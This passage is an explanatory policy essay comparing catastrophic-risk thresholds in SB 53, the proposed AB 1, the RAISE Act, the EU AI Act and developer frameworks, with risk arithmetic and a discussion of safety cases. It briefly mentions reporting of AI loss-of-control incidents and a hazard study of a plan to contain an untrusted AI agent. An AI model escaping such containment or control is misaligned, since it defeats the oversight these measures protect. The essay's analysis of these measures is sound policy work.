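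In December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also let a state agency shut down models in an emergency and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a favourable reading of the bill, it would also place outside evaluators inside the companies, lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, supports amending it. The legislature returns in January, so SB 53's current thresholds remain in force.

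### Thresholds in other rules

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The amended act adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law modelled on SB 53.

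The EU's AI Act defines harmful events and risks separately. A "serious incident" directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. A "systemic risk" comes from the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the capabilities that create such risks.

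Developers set their own thresholds, often much higher than SB 53's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures as an example. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to severe harm without giving a number.

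| Rule | Harm to people | Other harm | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage in one incident | Published frameworks and risk assessments |
| SB 53, loss of control | One death or bodily injury | None | Incident reports |
| RAISE Act as amended, catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports |
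| EU, serious incident | One death or serious harm to health | Serious harm to property, the environment, infrastructure or rights | Incident reports |
| EU, systemic risk | No number | No number | Risk assessment and mitigation |
| OpenAI's framework (2025), severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Choice of capabilities to track and safeguards to add |

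OpenAI's financial threshold is more than 100 times California's. SB 53 doesn't forbid a company from using a higher threshold internally, but the company must still assess risks that exceed California's thresholds.

Federal law could override the state rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal policy of removing regulation the administration considers burdensome, and the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations in March 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with federal reporting rules in place of compliance with the state's, if the federal rules are at least as strict.

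### Three invented events

Suppose a chatbot built on a frontier model tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a heart drug, and the user dies. Then suppose the same mistake kills 40 people in 40 homes over six months. Finally, suppose a company's AI agent installs a faulty setting in the card payment network it manages, payments stop across a continent for a day, and shops lose $1.2 billion in sales.

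| Event | Harm covered by SB 53's catastrophic risk | Reportable under SB 53 | EU serious incident | Severe harm for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death from wrong advice | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
| 40 such deaths | No | Probably not | Yes, 40 times | No |
| $1.2 billion outage | No | No | Uncertain | No |

SB 53 would not cover the 40 deaths because there are too few of them, they happened in separate incidents, and wrong medical advice is not among the kinds of conduct the law lists. Even 4,000 deaths of this kind would not count. Lowering the threshold to one death would let each death meet it separately, but wrong medical advice would still not be on the list. The deaths would become reportable if a court treated bad advice as a "loss of control", which SB 53 does not define, but that would stretch the term's ordinary meaning.

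The outage causes more than a billion dollars in losses but does not qualify as a catastrophe under SB 53 for other reasons. The agent made a mistake on an assigned task, so it neither attacked anyone nor evaded control. A court might also decide that lost sales are not "damage to, or loss of, property". European regulators would have to decide whether a stoppage that engineers reversed within a day counts as an irreversible disruption, or whether the losses count as serious harm to property.

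The EU's rule covers a single death, but only after it happens. Regulators would learn of the first overdose and might connect it with the second. The EU's definition of systemic risk could cover the faulty advice in advance, since the same model reaches millions of people, but the definition sets no number, so two assessors might reach different conclusions.

Aviation classifies a failure as catastrophic if it prevents continued safe flight and landing, regardless of how many people die. The loss of a cargo aircraft with two pilots is therefore in the same class as the loss of a full airliner, whereas SB 53's threshold would exclude the cargo aircraft. The difference has a practical reason. An aircraft maker is responsible for a known machine with a limited number of ways to crash, while a general-purpose model may contribute slightly to thousands of unrelated accidents. A law that treated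 every one as a catastrophe would overwhelm the state with reports. However, that is a better argument for sorting incidents after companies report them than for not requiring the reports.

### How developers look for catastrophic outcomes

SB 53 leaves developers to define the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They usually begin with a threat scenario, such as a person with little training who wants to release a known virus. Analysts divide the plan into steps, from obtaining the virus to growing and spreading it, and identify the steps that most people cannot complete today. They then test whether someone could complete those steps with the model's help. If so, the developer adds safeguards before release, such as filters that block the relevant answers.

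A model reaches the "High" threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Such thresholds are a stand-in for risk, since it is easier to test whether a model can explain a laboratory technique than to estimate how many people will die as a result.

Test results can still be hard to interpret. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it ran a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had not shown that the model had reached its threshold for stricter safeguards, but it could not rule this out, so it applied them as a precaution. The trial might have overstated the danger because it tested written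 plans rather than the ability to produce a virus, or understated it if more skilled users could have got better help from the same model.

Threat scenarios also cover only dangers that someone has imagined. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), by Lee, Zhu and colleagues, stresses that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. Some weaknesses appear only in tests that closely resemble real use.

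Leveson's STPA is a more systematic way to search for hazards because it starts from the losses to prevent. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) applied it to a published plan for containing an untrusted AI agent inside a company. Mylius listed unsafe control actions, traced how some could arise, and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. This study of one scenario by one analyst shows that the method can be used on a frontier model, but not that it finds most hazards or that companies would act on them.

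Probabilistic risk assessment goes further by attaching numbers. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate how often a chain of failures will end in disaster. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models prompted to act as experts supplied the estimates, based partly on AI systems' scores in hacking tests. The results indicate that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and lets attackers reach more targets.

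The breakdown is useful even if the totals are wrong, because it shows which step of an attack AI helps most, and so where a defence might do the most good. But estimating the probability of real damage from a test score requires judgement. Cyberattacks happen every day, so people can check such judgements against records of real attacks. AI-assisted biological attacks have no comparable record, so errors in judgement about them could go unnoticed.

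### Why a threshold for harm does not limit its probability

SB 53 counts a risk only if it is "material" but does not say what probability that means. Two developers could agree that 51 deaths would be a catastrophe, yet one might accept a 1 in 100 chance of it each year while the other accepted no more than 1 in a million. Aviation, by contrast, limits failures in its catastrophic class to one in a billion flight hours.

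Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has attached a probability to almost the same death toll that California uses. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years.

The choice of limit matters more when several companies run the same kind of risk. Take Brookings' upper estimate of eight companies, and assume that their risks are independent and constant for ten years, which makes 80 company-years. If each company accepts a risk of 1 in 100 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

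1 − (1 − 1/100)⁸⁰ ≈ 55%

At 1 in 5,000 a year, it is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)⁸⁰ ≈ 1.6%

In either case, all eight companies could publish frameworks with the same definition of catastrophe. A numerical limit would show the difference and let the public debate how much risk to accept, instead of leaving each company to decide in private. It would also give a safety team grounds to refuse a release before commercial pressure builds up.

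The objection is that nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to tell whether a company meets the limit. Consider an invented estimate for biological attacks:

attempts per year × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the model's help is decisive × chance of more than 50 casualties

An optimist might choose 1, 1%, 0.1% and 1%, which gives one catastrophe in 10 million years. A pessimist might choose 10, 50%, 10% and 20%, which gives one in 10 years. The estimates differ by a factor of a million, and the British limit lies between them. A company that wants to release its model could pick figures near the optimistic end without saying anything provably false. Boeing's rating of the MCAS hazard likewise depended on the optimistic assumption that pilots would respond within seconds.

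A limit can still be useful when the estimates are this poor. Suppose the company improves its safeguards so that they fail only 1 per cent of the time. The pessimist's figure falls from one catastrophe in 10 years to one in 500 years, which is still ten times the British limit. The company then knows that better filters alone cannot show the risk is low enough for release, and that it needs evidence about the other factors. If even the pessimist's figure fell below the limit, there would be a good case for release, provided the list of ways to cause a catastrophe was reasonably complete.

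*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers use limits on risk to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model. The paper argues that limits on risk are more principled, but that developers can measure capabilities more reliably. This seems the best use of numbers at present, as long as developers publish the reasoning that connects the two. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether a capability threshold corresponds to a risk of one in a million or one in ten.

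### Safety cases for frontier AI

A safety case can set out that reasoning. Lee and colleagues describe its usual structure as claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice cause a biological attack with more than 50 casualties. The developer might argue that a novice would have to complete certain laboratory steps, that the model gives no useful help with them, and that the testers tried hard enough to find any help it could give. The evidence would include test results and the opinions of virologists. This is an inability argument, and Lee and colleagues cite a template for making one about cyberattacks.

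A virologist who knows an easier route past one laboratory step can then challenge just that premise. SB 53 does not require such an argument. It requires only a framework, summaries of the assessments and their results, and a description of how the developer followed the framework. Companies may remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety. They have good reasons not to publish a list of the steps that stop people from making a weapon, but a reader who sees only "we assessed the risk and found it low" has little to examine.

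Safety cases work best for systems that stay the same after approval. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build products on a model whose owner may update it without notice, so the system in use may no longer be the one in the safety case. An inability argument is especially short-lived, because connecting the model to a database of laboratory procedures or replacing it with a successor that is better at biology could invalidate the argument. The developer would then have to argue from safeguards and show that they withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

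AI systems also lack a fixed standard of correct behaviour, so developers often argue that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. Lee and colleagues warn that nobody may ever have certified the older system as safe. For frontier models, the comparison can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each model is 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the risk doubles after about eight models (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), even though every safety case passes.

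A safety case also cannot supply missing evidence about how often a catastrophe will happen or decide how much risk people should bear. Lee and colleagues say that people who assess AI often have to infer how severe a harm would be because they have not observed it, which makes acceptable limits hard to set. A safety case can identify such a guess and explain its basis, but cannot remove the need for it. Someone independent also has to examine the evidence before a company relies on it. The outside evaluators proposed in Assembly Bill 1 could do this if they had access to the unpublished test results and were free to disagree with the company.
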